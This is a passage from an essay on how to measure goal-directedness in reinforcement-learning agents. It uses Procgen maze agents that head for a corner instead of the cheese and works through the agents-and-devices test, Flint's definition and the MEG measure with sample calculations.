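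Procgen mazes would add another difficulty. In a maze without loops, a greedy run that stops on a square has taken the shortest route there. If every square is a possible goal, the square where the run stops is a goal that predicts the whole run up to that point. Suppose the mouse walks 48 steps into a dead end and gets stuck. By Orseau and colleagues' formula, the agent description gives this walk a probability of at least 1/(337 × 49), or about 1 in 16,500. The 337 is the number of possible goals, and the 49 comes from not knowing in advance how reliable the mouse is.

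A list of reactions would usually do much worse on a winding route, because the square ahead doesn't determine which way to turn at a junction. So the test would tend to classify a stuck mouse as having the dead end as its goal. A better version would use goals that carry over from maze to maze, such as "the cheese" or "the top-right square", and require a single goal to predict runs in all the mazes.

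### One wrong goal or several

Langosco and colleagues propose a single goal for each agent, such as the upper right corner for the maze agent, but say that it is enough for their purposes to show that some plausible proxy exists. For CoinRun, they mention "a tall, left-facing wall" as an alternative to the right-hand end.

A single wrong goal fits the reported behavior of the fixed-corner agent, but not that of the 5x5 agent. The 5x5 agent reached the cheese in most of the mazes where it had to choose, and in seed 0 it settles at neither the cheese nor the corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. They base this on the finding that a few distances predict where the mouse goes, which would be surprising if it picked a goal at random.

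Turner also argues that "go to the top-right 5x5 block" isn't a goal that earns full reward in training, because the mouse still has to find the cheese once it gets there. A rough estimate supports him. In a large maze, the block has perhaps 15 or 16 open squares (nine rooms and six or seven passages), and a direct route through it to the corner covers five to nine of them. A mouse that went to the corner and stopped would find the cheese only about a third to three fifths of the time, whereas the trained agent found it in nearly every training episode.

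Turner uses this to argue against the idea that training first selects the policies with the highest reward and that inductive biases only break ties. If that were so, the 5x5 agent should always go to the cheese. A reader doubted that anyone holds such a strict view, since selecting by reward first would also favour networks that memorize their training data. The argument rules out the block as the agent's only goal, but it doesn't rule out a single compound policy, such as heading for the top right until the cheese is close enough to have an effect, which would also earn nearly full reward. Whether that policy has one goal or two depends partly on how we describe it.

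The number of end states doesn't show how many goals an agent has. A mouse that always went to the nearer of two pieces of cheese would have two end states and two basins, but only one goal. Conversely, a mouse drawn to both the cheese and the corner has only one end state when the cheese is in the corner.

Some patterns of arrows would be better evidence. In the ten-square example, one version of the mouse moved back and forth forever between the decision square and the next square towards the cheese. A mouse with fixed preferences would have no reason to do this unless it valued those two squares or was exactly indifferent. If maps of the 5x5 agent showed many such loops at forks, that would support the view that several influences compete, although a few loops could be mistakes. The view that the agent has several goals also needs evidence of this kind, because one can always add another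 goal to explain another end state.

A commenter on the team's statistics expected this complexity to disappear as agents improve, making "it is trying to get the cheese" both the simplest and the most accurate description, perhaps even below human-level ability. The commenter proposed training DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, on the same mazes. They gave a medium or larger version even odds of getting the cheese more than 90% of the time in the test mazes, and about a 20% chance of getting it more than 99% of the time.

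One of the researchers replied that anything above 90% would be somewhat surprising and anything above 99% very surprising. They also argued that the existing network was strong enough for its task, because a network with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training. Even the agent trained with a 15x15 region sometimes goes to the corner. Nobody appears to have published the DreamerV3 experiment.

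A high success rate would support the commenter's description of runs from the usual start, even if the agent could still get trapped in dead ends that those runs never enter. Most people would say such an agent was trying to get the cheese, so a single-goal description can be good even when there are several attractors.

### Moving right without a destination

An agent that follows a rule such as "always move right" converges on the end wall without representing the wall or any other end state. Flint's definition has trouble with this rule because it gives a direction but no final configuration, and the target set exists only because the wall stops the runner. Flint notes a similar problem with a person trying to make money, since a bank balance has no upper limit. A reader suggested replacing the target set with a score that the system tends to increase, which would cover "further right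 is better".

The result of the agents-and-devices test depends on the list of possible goals. Suppose a runner crosses a row of 20 empty squares in a 20x20 grid, facing right throughout. Using the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, these 19 moves have a probability of 1/1,540 under the device description. Under the agent description with 400 possible goals, the probability is about 1/8,000, so the runner looks like a device. With only four possible goals, including the end of the row, the probability under the agent description would be about 1/80, and the same runner would look like an agent. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to choose sensible weights for the possible goals.

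Their gridworld check also included only goals of the form "be on this square", so it could not have detected an agent that wanted to be as far right as possible. Adding that goal would help only in levels where it predicts different behavior from the rule "always move right". For example, if the path right led around a barrier, an agent with the goal would first go left, while an agent following the rule would keep pushing against the barrier. The usual CoinRun tests give little chance to observe this difference because the levels run from left to right, whereas mazes regularly require detours.

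### Measuring how well a goal predicts the moves

A yes-or-no answer may be the wrong thing to ask for. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a continuous measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It starts from a possible goal, written as a utility function, and considers every level of competence at pursuing it. For each level, it takes the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that much utility on average. MEG is the amount by which the best of these policies beats uniform guessing at predicting the real one:

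**MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(action) − log(1/k)) ]**

Here k is the number of possible actions, β sets the level of competence, and the sum runs over the decisions in an episode. In the paper's simplest example, cheese appears to the left or right of a mouse, which goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction scores −0.50 and guessing scores −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, MEG would be at its maximum, 0.69.

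Nobody seems to have computed MEG for the Procgen agents, but a crude version is easy to calculate. If each of the 5x5 agent's 5,239 runs counts as one choice between the cheese and the corner, with the cheese chosen 71.4% of the time, MEG for the cheese is about 0.09. It is also 0.09 for the corner, because consistently avoiding a goal scores the same as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give +0.09 for the cheese and −0.09 for the corner. Either way, neither goal alone predicts this agent's choices well.

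A utility function that depended on the distances in the maze would score higher. But MEG takes the best result from whatever set of utility functions the researcher allows, so enlarging the set can never lower the score. A description with several goals always does at least as well as one with only one of those goals, so a higher score isn't enough reason to prefer it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could penalise complicated utility functions.

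They also prove a theorem that applies to the fixed-corner agent. If a policy's actions affect one thing only through another, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards the second as towards the first. When the cheese is always in the corner, the mouse's moves affect whether it gets the cheese only through the squares it visits. On the training levels, MEG is therefore at least as high for places as for cheese, whatever the agent has learned.

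MEG is lower for easy goals, because when many policies do well at a goal, doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues measured the MEG of the best policy for goals of different sizes in a small grid with a cliff. It fell from 37.8 for a one-square goal to 16.8 for a three-square goal, then rose slightly to 18.9 for four squares. CoinRun's end wall is an easy goal by this standard.

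MEG also depends on which parts of the environment a policy reaches, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move sends them to different places. In a maze, changing a single arrow at a decision square could have the same effect. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might still predict behaviour after the environment changes, while spurious ones would not, but they leave measuring this to future work.

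Simpler scores have problems too, because they can depend on when counting stops. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the share of runs that end at the goal and the share of actions that an optimal policy might have taken. Suppose a mouse ignores the cheese, walks 30 steps to the decision square and another 20 to the corner, and stays there until the episode ends at 500 steps. Only the first 30 steps are also optimal for reaching the cheese, so its accuracy at pursuing the cheese is 60% if the count stops when it reaches the corner and 6% if the count continues to the end of the episode.
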